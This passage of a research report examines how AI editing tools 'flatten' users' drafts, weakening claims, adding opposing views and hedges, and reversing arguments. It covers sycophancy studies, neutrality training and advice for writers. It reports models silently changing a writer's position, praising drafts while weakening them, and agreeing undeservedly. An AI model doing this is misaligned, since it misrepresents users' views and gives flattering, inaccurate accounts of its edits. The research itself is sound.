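Developers also train models to avoid taking sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. They include answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal, and avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree. Anthropic also wants Claude to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible.

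These rules are sensible for a chatbot's own answers, but they would damage an opinion piece if the model applied them to a user's draft. For example, opponents of a British cut to housing benefit for tenants with spare rooms called it the "bedroom tax". If a model changed this to "the spare-room policy" in a letter opposing the cut, the letter would lose the accusation that the cut is a tax. A model that applied these rules to rewriting would probably weaken political texts on both sides, remove loaded words and give opposing views more space. It would probably change non-political texts less, such as a letter about a neighbour's hedge.

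The companies' tests of political bias don't cover edits, so they can't show whether this happens. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the two prompts in each pair coming from opposing political viewpoints. Some prompts asked for persuasive essays. A Claude model judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and detailed. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity.

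A model that weakened a Democrat's essay and a Republican's essay equally could get a perfect score for even-handedness in this sense, so the score doesn't measure fidelity. Anthropic also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views, including with words such as "however" and "although". Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its responses, more than any other model in the test. This may help a reader who has asked a question, but when a model edits a finished argument, each new "however" could introduce an objection that the writer had decided to leave out.

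According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, acting as an automated judge, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was neutral in tone but didn't do what the prompt asked. If a developer used a judge like this in training, the assistant could learn that a neutral response is good enough even when someone asks for an argument. Anthropic doesn't say that it has used a judge this way.

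OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. The test counts a response as biased if, among other things, it amplifies the user's political stance or covers only one side of an issue. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. A model that has learned not to amplify a user's stance might also tone down an angry letter. But the test doesn't count one-sided coverage as bias if the user has asked for a one-sided explanation, so a model that has learned this exception should be able to leave an op-ed one-sided.

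The editing experiments suggest that even-handedness in answers doesn't fully carry over to edits. In the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far more arguments against gun control than arguments for it, although OpenAI had published its bias test well before that model appeared. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the three models whose drafts, taken together, made writers seem more extreme in the study by Röttger and colleagues. Training for political neutrality may still soften some edits, but evidently not all.

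A researcher could test part of this explanation fairly easily by having the same model edit the same political letters with and without Anthropic's guidelines on even-handedness in the system prompt. Anthropic includes these guidelines in the system prompt for Claude's own chat product, and says that the system prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's responses. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow the guidelines. If the letters edited with the guidelines were more neutral, the guidelines would be part of the cause, though the test wouldn't show the effect of the character training.

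### The model's own opinions

A model may also move a text toward the view it would express if asked. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate correlation between models' stated opinions and the direction of their edits, with atheism as a clear exception.

A model's own beliefs don't seem to explain changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues asked models about the scientific claims they had rewritten, and combined each model's stance and certainty into a single score for how strongly it supported or opposed the claim. If beliefs drove the changes, claims that a model supported should have become firmer and claims that it opposed should have become weaker. The correlation was about −0.1 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and −1 means that they are opposite. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of claims, the one the model supported more would have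 gained more certainty about 45% of the time. Belem and colleagues treat this as no meaningful link.

The two results are compatible, since the direction of a stance and its certainty can change for different reasons. A model could make posts more favourable to gun control because posts favouring it are common in the training data, and still drop "may" from claims about cells whether or not it would endorse those claims.

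The political correlation also doesn't prove that opinions cause the edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different developers expressed similar opinions and introduced similar shifts. They suggest that this may reflect training on much of the same internet text. If most online writing about marijuana supports legalization, the same phrases could appear in a model's answers and in its edits without either affecting the other.

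Some evidence suggests that opinions appear early in training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training. The versions' political stances pointed in the same direction and differed only in strength. The base version's stance wasn't statistically significant on two of the eight policy issues, but that may only mean it was bad at answering the questions. Later training therefore seems to have strengthened or clarified views the model had already picked up, at least in this family.

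### Telling the causes apart

Averaging over raters can't explain firmer medical statements, and a low score for hedges can't explain a neutral op-ed. Researchers have found both kinds of change, so a single cause is unlikely to explain all the shifts. The causes do make different predictions, including about when in training a shift should first appear:

| Possible cause | Expected change in a rewrite | When it should appear |
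|---|---|---|
| Usual wording of a genre | Toward the genre's normal level of confidence | In the base model |
| Sample answers | Arguments turn into explanations | After training on sample answers |
| Raters with opposing views | Toward neutral, or toward the majority's side | After preference training |
| Low scores for hedges | Cautious claims become firmer | After preference training |
| Training for even-handedness | Fewer loaded terms and more opposing views in political texts | After that training, or when the system prompt asks for it |
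| The model's own opinions | Toward the model's stated view | Possibly in the base model, and more strongly later |

To find which stage of training introduces the shifts, a researcher could have versions of one model from successive stages rewrite the same drafts. OLMo would be a good choice because its developer publishes such versions. A base model may not respond to "improve this letter", since it only continues text, but the researcher could show it several drafts, each followed by a careful revision, and then a new draft to continue from. The revisions would have to keep each writer's position, or the examples would teach the model to change it.

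No published experiment seems to do this for positions or expressed certainty. *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025) comes fairly close. It trained a model on examples of paraphrases and then on people's rankings, in order to produce particular types of paraphrase. A similar set-up could show whether training on rankings also makes claims firmer or more neutral.

A shift that appeared after preference training could come from anything the raters liked, including a smoother style. A stronger test would change only one feature of the reward. Fein and colleagues' method makes this possible for hedges. A researcher could train two copies of an assistant, one with an ordinary reward model and one with the hedging direction removed from the reward model, and ask both to paraphrase the same radiology sentences. If low scores for hedges cause the shift, the second copy should keep more of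 the radiologists' hedges.

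## How flattening relates to sycophancy

Assistant models often side with their users, yet some of their edits weaken the writer's case. Developers already test for sycophancy and try to reduce it. That work should also reduce flattening if flattening is a form of sycophancy, but it could make flattening worse if flattening is the opposite of sycophancy.

### What sycophancy tests measure

Researchers use "sycophancy" to describe several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they framed a situation.

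Several current tests build on those in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants gave the same argument, poem or maths solution warmer feedback if the user claimed to have written it. They also accepted false premises. One assistant could identify a poem by John Donne, but analysed it as Sylvia Plath's when a user attributed it to her.

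Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed the odds by much.

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable". A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial had liked the update, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

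### Deserved and undeserved agreement

A model that agrees with a correct user is being accurate, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Their automated grader first labels the claim, for example as valid, contested or invalid, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 examples. In every mismatch, it labeled a response as undeserved agreement when most annotators did not, so the absolute rates of sycophancy it produces are probably somewhat high.

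Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the grader to check whether human raters really prefer agreeable answers. These are the results for three public datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for more agreeable answers is weak, and often strongest where the user was right. It also depends on who the raters are and what researchers ask them to judge. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena raters leaned toward the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it.

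Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained versions of a small Llama model on the resulting grades. One set of instructions rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to emphasise these values gave undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The researchers chose the 20 values because they expected this effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

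Telling a model about the user had the larger effect. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised undeserved agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The taxonomy in this study covers what a model endorses and how. The content can be a factual claim, a moral judgment about other people, the user's beliefs about themselves, the user's work or plans, or a belief about the AI itself. The endorsement can take seven forms:

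- explicit agreement
- omission of relevant concerns
- implicit agreement, for instance through hedged or "balanced" wording
- abandoning a sound position under pressure
- matching the user's certainty
- deferring to the user when the model should engage critically
- false balance toward absent parties

False balance toward absent parties means hedging a correct claim, or treating unequal positions as equal, to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. It is the closest concept to flattening in sycophancy research. The Mill Street rewrite does something similar when it calls the shopkeepers' worries "understandable concerns".

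The same words can count as different forms of sycophancy depending on what the user said. In one example from the study, a user asks how vaccines cause autism and the model replies that the science is "complex and still debated". Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify this as implicit agreement with the user. If the user had correctly said that vaccines don't cause autism, the same reply would be false balance in favor of people who think they do.

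However, this category doesn't fit edits neatly, because it requires a correct claim and whether to close Mill Street is a matter of judgment. The taxonomy also excludes text that a model writes on the user's behalf, because the model isn't speaking as itself. False balance isn't one of the grader's seven response types, so the headline figures don't show how common it is.

### Being considerate without giving way

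Some language that looks sycophantic is just polite. Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, such as acknowledging it, hedging one's own claims and stressing points of agreement. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether common sycophancy measures penalise such language. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite Reddit comments that told people they had behaved badly, making the comments more receptive without changing the verdict.

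The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of the rewrites, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply. In a separate experiment, 200 readers rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for model-written comments.

This rewriting experiment shows that a model can make a text much gentler without changing its conclusion. But the check covered only the verdict, so a comment could go from "you were completely wrong" to "I think you were probably in the wrong" and pass, although the second version is less firm.

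In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured what users think of a less agreeable assistant. They instructed GPT-5.4 mini to be objective in one version and sycophantic in two others, and left a fourth uninstructed for comparison. Under repeated pressure from a mistaken user, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But the objective version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction from people who discussed policy with the assistant.

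The instructions changed the assistant's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also suggests that users like only some kinds of sycophancy, because it links a model's excitement, but not its obsequiousness, to positive impressions. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions of the assistant. The assistant wasn't allowed to rewrite the emails, so the study can't show whether a sycophantic editor weakens a text.

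### Flattening as sycophancy toward imagined readers

Flattening could be an attempt to please the text's readers, including those who disagree with it. One Twitter user in the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues wrote that Jesus "wasn't real". Gemma 3 12B replaced this with a post saying that his impact on history is undeniable "whether you believe in his divinity or not". The new post offers something to both believers and unbelievers but drops the writer's point. Preference training could teach a model to write like this, because raters who compare two versions of a stranger's letter are themselves readers of it. Isley and colleagues' results show that readers like considerate language.

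The best evidence against this account comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four recent models factual questions along with a user's wrong answer. In one condition, they told the models that the user would see the reply, and in the other, that only an independent grader would. The wrong answer swayed the models about equally in both. If a model doesn't adjust to a user who will see its reply, it seems less likely to adjust to readers nobody has mentioned. But they also told the models that only factual correctness would count, whereas a writer normally considers the audience.

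A bigger problem is that imagined readers can explain almost any result. A researcher could say that posts move toward gun control because the imagined readers favour it, or that a radiologist's "may" disappears because they dislike doubt. The account yields firm predictions only when the researcher specifies the audience.

### Flattening as a separate habit from the same training

Preference training might instead produce two largely unrelated habits, because raters may like both a chatbot that agrees with them and prose that sounds measured. A reward for social harmony could encourage both habits, since it would favour an assistant that avoids correcting the user and a letter that avoids offending the shopkeepers.

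The stage of training at which sycophancy appears is consistent with a link to flattening. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. Osman and colleagues found that neutral answers to political posts also become more common after that further training.

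Sycophancy seems to consist of several habits, which makes it more plausible that flattening is another. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used a model's internal numbers to perfectly separate three kinds of sycophancy that were hard to tell apart from the text alone. Shapira and colleagues reduced a model's deference to users' false claims by removing 1,000 of its billions of weights. This also made the model less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, but it had no consistent effect on excessive praise or validation.

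Hedging and sycophancy can also vary separately. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers to be more and less sycophantic in seven steps. Judged sycophancy changed steeply, while the rate of hedging changed only modestly.

Critics of this account can point out that the shared origin is mostly an assumption. In the data Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, human raters only weakly preferred agreement. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contribute to it. Even if flattening and sycophancy appeared after the same stage, they could have different causes within that stage.

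### Flattening as the reverse of sycophancy

A sycophantic editor would presumably tell writers that they are right and make their case sound stronger. On this account, sycophancy counteracts flattening, which occurs when the model is only weakly inclined to side with the user.

Some models sharpen the positions people give them. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had nine models argue about 112 propositions from an assigned position, such as "agree" or "agree strongly". A second copy of the model then read each argument and judged its position. All nine models turned moderate positions into extreme ones more often than the reverse. GPT-5.4 made about 82% of the moderate positions extreme and under 1% of the extreme ones moderate. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme. A model may write a neutral essay for someone who never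 stated an opinion, and this is also consistent with sharpening, because the model then has no opinion to flatter.

Some of the sharpening in *Stance Drift* happened when the model read the arguments, which weakens this evidence. Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether society should abandon AI. When the assigned position was "disagree", GPT-5.4 consistently read the arguments as strong disagreement, but the majority of the human readers never did. When it was "agree", the human majority read all 20 arguments as disagreeing, and arguing against an assigned position isn't flattery.

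It is also unclear whether sharpening writers' views pleases them. A person who mildly supports a ban may not want to sound extreme. People who relied heavily on a chatbot were about as satisfied with essays that sounded less like them, so a flattened text can please its writer too.

The separate-habit account fits the current evidence best, but partly because it predicts so little. Experiments for which the accounts predict different results would be more informative.

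### Three ways to tell the accounts apart

A researcher could give a model the same letter many times and change only what the user says about it. Suppose the letter argues for closing Mill Street. The user could say "I wrote this" or "someone else wrote this", could profess strong or mild agreement with the letter, or could name its audience as the campaigners or the shopkeepers. The accounts predict different effects on the edited letter's position:

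| Change to the request | Imagined readers | Separate habit | Reverse of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wrote this" instead of "someone else wrote this" | No difference | No difference | Firmer |
| User strongly agrees with the letter instead of mildly | No difference | No difference | Firmer |
| User strongly disagrees with the letter instead of agreeing | No difference | No difference | Weaker |
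| Letter is for the shopkeepers instead of the campaigners | Weaker | No difference | No difference |

The best test of the reverse account is a user who strongly disagrees with the letter. If the user says "someone else wrote this, and I think it's wrong", a sycophantic model would weaken the letter, while a model that flattens out of fixed habit would edit it as before.

In these comparisons, the researcher should score the claim separately from the tone, because a good human editor would also write more gently to shopkeepers. The original letter should state its position fully, because otherwise a user's strong agreement gives the model a legitimate reason to make the letter firmer. The set should include letters against closing the street, in case the model favours one side. If changing the user or audience makes no difference, the researcher needs to check that the model took in that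 information, as Shapira and colleagues did.

No published study appears to have compared edits of the same draft with and without a claim of authorship. The nearest result comes from Naveed and Fain, who compared GPT-5.4 mini's feedback on a piece of work with and without a statement from the user. Leaving out ties, the model without added instructions was more positive in 79.5% of comparisons when the user added "I wrote" the work, and in 45.6% when the user added "I did not write" it. A claim of authorship can therefore affect a model's feedback on a text, and may or may not affect how the model edits it.

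The closest experiments on conviction and audience also didn't give the model a draft to rewrite. Liu and colleagues varied how strongly the model should agree with a proposition, and Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the answer to a factual question.

A researcher could run an easier experiment by using Naveed and Fain's instructions to have objective and sycophantic assistants edit the same letters. If the most sycophantic assistant flattened the letters least, this would support the reverse account. If all of them flattened the letters equally, flattening would appear to be separate from sycophancy.

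### Praise for the draft and a weaker letter back

Sycophancy and flattening can occur in one exchange. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the chatbot softened a writer's thesis by changing "not needed for happiness" to "not strictly necessary for happiness". It also called the writer's draft "an intriguing exploration", and later praised the revised essay as "much improved".

In a starker version of the Mill Street case, the chatbot might call the draft powerful and persuasive, say it has only improved the flow, and return the version asking the council to "consider whether restricting traffic" might help. A test of agreement in conversation compares the model's own statements with the user's views, and here those statements would contain praise and no disagreement. The letter itself wouldn't count under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rules, because the model wrote it in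 the user's voice.

Including the letter in such a test wouldn't necessarily help. A judge looking for validation and indirectness might raise the sycophancy score because of the letter's warm, tentative language, as happened with Isley and colleagues' receptive comments. But that language would be considerate to the shopkeepers, to the detriment of the user the model was supposedly flattering.

A chatbot could also do the opposite, telling the user that closing the street is a mistake and then correcting only the letter's spelling. It would get a low score for agreement, and the letter would still ask the council to close the street. To detect both problems, a researcher has to judge the model's comments against the merits of the user's claims and compare the edited letter with the draft.

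## Getting an edit that keeps the position

Writers can compare an edited text with their draft themselves, and the comparison is much easier if they decide what they want to keep before they ask for help. Suppose a swimming coach has drafted this letter to the trust that runs the local pools:

> I have coached at the outdoor pool for nine years. The trust should open it in May instead of July, provided it can hire two more lifeguards. Every school in the district has lost its swimming lessons, and an earlier opening may bring some of them back. The trust says heating the pool costs too much, but it spent more than that last year on a new logo. Anyone who can't see this is an idiot.

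The trustees who will read this letter chose July. The letter also contains a mistake, because only four of the district's six schools have lost their lessons. A good editor would want to change something, and the coach needs to decide how much.

### Decide what the editor may change

The editor can fix spelling, grammar and clumsy sentences without asking. The editor should leave the month, the condition about lifeguards and the word "may" as they are. Other changes, such as correcting the number of schools, could improve the letter but would alter what it says, so the editor should suggest them and let the coach decide.

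The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have published rules that mostly support this division. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states that a model asked to "transform" a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should change only what the user asked. In a chat, the model may also tell the user that other changes are warranted.

In OpenAI's example of this rule, a user asks the model to label the types of the variables in a short program that finds the smallest number in a list. The program mistakenly starts its search from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. In the ideal reply, the model adds the labels, leaves the bug alone and points it out underneath. By the same logic, if the coach asks a model to fix the grammar in her letter, it should leave "Every school" as it is and ask her whether it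 is true.

When another program will use the output, however, the model should make the requested changes without comment. An "Improve" button in an email program may well work this way, so a writer who presses it might never see a warning that a chatbot would have given.

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, a document that Anthropic uses to train its models, that a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making "substantive edits to content" would interpret the request too liberally. They want Claude to voice its concerns but respect users' decisions about their own affairs. They also object to Claude doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why.

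Both companies want their models to be even-handed on contested questions, but this applies mainly to what a model says for itself. OpenAI's model defaults to an objective point of view but should generally argue for any side if a user asks. In one example, a user wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys, and the ideal reply makes the case. Users can also turn off the default. In another example, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear about both sides, and the ideal reply agrees and keeps to the user's perspective. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be reticent about its own opinions on topics such as abortion. Neither company's guidance gives a model a reason to add the trustees' case to the coach's letter.

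These documents describe the companies' aims, and both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes fall short. In the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts in favour of it, despite an instruction to keep the user's meaning. The rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect how they treat a claim like "Every school".

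A writer who uses another company's editing tool has less protection. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. One of its examples of acceptable behaviour is a model that opposes affirmative action because a business told it to, and OpenAI notes that users may not know about the instruction.

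### When a softer letter is a better one

An editor should soften some claims. If a coach writes that every school has dropped swimming lessons, a trustee who knows that two schools still have them has an excuse to ignore the rest of the letter. "Four of the six schools" is a weaker claim but much harder to dismiss. "Some schools" would also be true, but it leaves out the number, which helps the coach's case.

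An editor can also cut the insult, because it adds no information about the pool and the reasons for opening in May don't depend on it. The remark about the logo is unfriendly too, but it also makes the argument that the trust can find money when it wants to. Removing it to be polite would leave the trust's point about heating unanswered.

A hostile audience is a good reason to change the tone, and Isley and colleagues' rewritten Reddit comments show that a model can change it without changing the conclusion. The coach could open by thanking the trustees for keeping the pool running and still ask for May in the next sentence.

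Someone might argue that the model should just make these changes, because the coach asked for a better letter, a letter that persuades the trustees is better, and few people want to approve a list of suggestions for a five-sentence text. That is a fair argument for changing the insult, and the coach could save time by approving changes of that kind in advance.

It is a weaker argument for changing her claims, because she has information that the model lacks. She may have already sent two polite letters, or may plan to publish this one. Models also misjudge which claims need softening. In Liao and colleagues' study, some of GPT-6 Astra's changes toward caution were warranted and others were unnecessary. Changes like these are worth suggesting, but an editor shouldn't make them silently.

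If the coach hears that "Every school" is wrong and wants to keep it anyway, OpenAI's general approach is for the model to raise a concern briefly and then respect the user's decision. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a resignation letter by tomorrow but has previously said that saving for a home is a top priority. The ideal reply mentions the savings before drafting anything, rather than quietly producing a milder letter that leaves room to stay. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude may decline part of a task but should be open about not helping.

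### Write the claim down first

Before asking for help, the coach should write one sentence that states her claim, how sure she is of it and any conditions:

> The trust should definitely open the pool in May if it can hire two more lifeguards, because this may bring back some school swimming lessons.

The sentence shows that she is sure what the trust should do but unsure how many lessons will return, two levels of certainty that an editor could easily confuse. If she can't write the sentence, she hasn't settled on a claim yet, and a model asked to polish her draft may choose one for her.

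Writing the claim down before reading the rewrite matters because people who see an assistant's ideas before forming their own may start building on them, as Bhat and colleagues found. If the coach waits until she has read a fluent rewrite to state her claim, she may describe the rewrite's position instead of her own and not notice the difference.

She can also give the sentence to the model, but she should send the full draft with it. In Röttger and colleagues' study, giving the model a full draft roughly halved the distortion, while telling it to preserve the writer's stance made little difference, so the sentence is probably more useful to the coach than to the model.

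If she changes her mind while editing, perhaps because of the model's comment that May is too cold for young children, she should change the sentence stating her position before she changes the letter, so that the new position is one she chose.

### Comments, line edits or a full rewrite

A writer can ask a model for comments on a draft, for a list of specific changes, or for a new version. The evidence on each option comes from different studies that used different texts, so this comparison is rough.

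| Request | What the model can change | Main risk | Work for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | Nothing directly | Flattery, or advice that shifts the writer's own view | Rewriting everything by hand |
| Marked line edits | Only what the writer accepts | Small changes that add up | Judging each change |
| Full rewrite | Everything | Losing a claim without noticing | Comparing two whole texts |

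Asking for comments is safest for the text because every word remains the writer's own. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who used the chatbot lightly wrote essays much like the control group's, although they had chosen how much to use it. But comments can be too positive. GPT-5.4 mini rated a piece of work much more favorably when Naveed and Fain's prompt said the user had written it, so the coach might get franker comments if she doesn't mention that the letter is hers. She could also ask how a trustee who prefers July would reply, which gives the model a reason to look for weaknesses without changing the letter.

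The coach needs line edits she can accept or reject one at a time. Comparing a full rewrite with her draft in a word processor doesn't always produce these. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that models tend to scatter interdependent changes across a text. If a model turns "the trust should open it" into "the pool's opening by the trust should happen", a writer who accepts only half of the changes gets nonsense. People more often group related changes into one edit.

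It therefore helps to ask the model for the exact words each edit would replace, along with the replacement. General-purpose models can do this fairly well. Ziegenbein and colleagues asked GPT-5 for edits in this form to 225 rude, unclear or otherwise inappropriate arguments from online discussions. According to their automatic checks, 93.5% of the edits stayed close in meaning to the original sentence, but only 67.5% left the sentence at least as fluent when applied alone. The coach will probably have to repair the grammar around some of the edits she accepts.

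A full rewrite makes sense when the draft is in the wrong order, repeats itself or is in a language the writer doesn't know well. It is the hardest kind of edit to check because changes to the claim are hard to spot among changes to everything else. Liking the result is also a poor check, since participants in Röttger and colleagues' study often preferred versions that misrepresented them.

The coach's letter is short and already in a sensible order, so line edits would suit it best.

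### What instructions achieve

Belem and colleagues tested whether better instructions stop models from changing how certain a scientific finding sounds. They added three to their original prompts, one after another. The first told the model to keep the meaning intact, the next told it not to add unsupported content, and the last told it not to shift the certainty of the original. These are the averages across five models:

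| Prompt | Paraphrases with changed certainty | News-style rewrites with changed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| With all three instructions | 40.1% | 41.9% |

So the instructions prevented about a fifth of the changes in paraphrases and about a third in news-style rewrites.

Before the instruction about certainty was added to the other two, the share of paraphrases that became more certain fell only from 26.7% to 24.6%, and increases in certainty were still 1.4 times as common as decreases. After it was added, the share fell to 19.4%, and increases and decreases were about equally common. Because this instruction was tested only in combination with the other two, the experiment doesn't show how well it would work alone.

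Because the numbers are equal, the average change in certainty might be close to zero even though about 40% of the rewrites had changed, so looking only at the average could be misleading. A newspaper that edits thousands of findings might care about the average. The coach has only one letter, and an opposite error in somebody else's won't help her. Some of the remaining changes are probably noise in the measurement.

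Other instructions have had mixed results. In Chen and Chen's study, limiting Llama to grammar, spelling and punctuation worked far better than asking it to keep the writer's tone. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling models to avoid inaccuracies backfired for some of them. An instruction seems to work best when it limits what the model may change or names the exact feature it must keep, and "be accurate" does neither.

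For the coach's letter, a request might read:

> Here is my claim in one sentence, followed by a letter that argues for it. Suggest up to eight changes. For each, give my exact words, your replacement and your reason. You may remove insults. Don't add or remove a condition, a "may" or an opposing argument. If you think a claim is false or exaggerated, tell me separately and leave the wording alone.

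Nobody has tested this exact wording, but it follows from the evidence above and from OpenAI's rule that users can override the default of presenting both sides. Without the limit of eight changes, the model may rewrite the whole letter in small pieces.

A writer who wants another round of edits should compare the result with her original draft, because small changes can add up. They did when Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase sentences about X-rays.

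### Rewarding small edits

Since instructions leave many changes in place, developers may have to train models to edit differently. Ziegenbein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters to make online arguments more appropriate:

1. The model reads an argument and returns a list of edits, each with a passage and its replacement.
2. Three automatic checks assess each edit separately. They test whether the sentence stays similar in meaning, whether it is still fluent, and whether the pattern of deletions and additions resembles the way people edit.
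3. A program applies only the edits that pass all three checks, and a classifier scores how appropriate the resulting argument is.
4. Training makes lists of edits with higher rewards more likely.

The researchers based the three checks on a collection of 172,692 edits that people had made to Wikipedia pages, news articles and scientific papers. The reward for a list of edits is

reward = α × appropriateness + (1 − α) × share of edits that pass

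where α sets how much the tone of the whole argument counts compared with the quality of the edits. Suppose α is 0.5, the model suggests four edits, three pass, and the edited argument scores 0.6 for appropriateness. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. If the fourth edit would have made the argument more polite by changing its meaning, and the first check catches this, the edit adds nothing to the appropriateness score and lowers the share that pass.

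The results show what fidelity costs:

| Model | Edits that passed all three checks | Arguments that became appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without this training | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama rewarded only for appropriateness | 31.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama rewarded for appropriateness and all three checks | 66.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5 with instructions only | 61.8% | 61.8% |

A model rewarded only for appropriateness made nearly every argument appropriate, but fewer than a third of its edits were acceptable. Adding the checks made the edits much better, but the model then made barely more arguments appropriate than it had before training. GPT-5 came close to the trained model on the checks without any special training, so the method may be most useful for making a small, cheap model edit as carefully as a large one.

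Three native English speakers also scored 200 edits from 1 to 5. The trained model's edits averaged 4.41 for similarity in meaning, compared with 4.29 for Llama without the training and 3.13 for an older system that rewrites whole arguments. The improvement over plain Llama was small, and only the gain in fluency was statistically significant. The gap was larger between the two models that suggested edits and the older system that rewrote everything, although the older system also used a weaker model.

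Ziegenbein and colleagues then had the trained model edit its own output until the share of appropriate arguments stopped rising, which took 11 rounds. Each edit stayed nearly as close as before to the text it changed, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to about 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe the result as "a generic state of appropriateness", reached by sacrificing what the writer meant.

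When human raters compared the versions for overall quality, they ranked the 11-round version first 82% of the time and the one-round version first 9% of the time. A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would reward the drift. So a friend who tells the coach that the new letter is better may be right about the prose without having noticed that the letter now asks for something else.

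The method has other weaknesses. Its check on meaning compares embeddings, which can rate contradictory sentences as very similar, so it would probably allow a model to delete "may". Editing single sentences also can't easily fix a letter whose argument is in the wrong order. The method also depends on someone's definition of "appropriate", and this study's definition counts a lack of openness to discussion as a fault, so a model could improve its score by making a firm writer sound more willing to compromise. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that such tools could be used to police people's tone, with the greatest harm to groups whose style of argument differs from the training data. They recommend that a person approve every edit.

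### Rejecting bad rewrites and learning from writers

A developer could add a check before the user sees the result, without changing the editing model. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second model compare each candidate rewrite with its source and reject any that sound more or less certain than the source. They haven't tested this, but if each rewrite independently had a 40% chance of changing the certainty, all five candidates in a batch would do so only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

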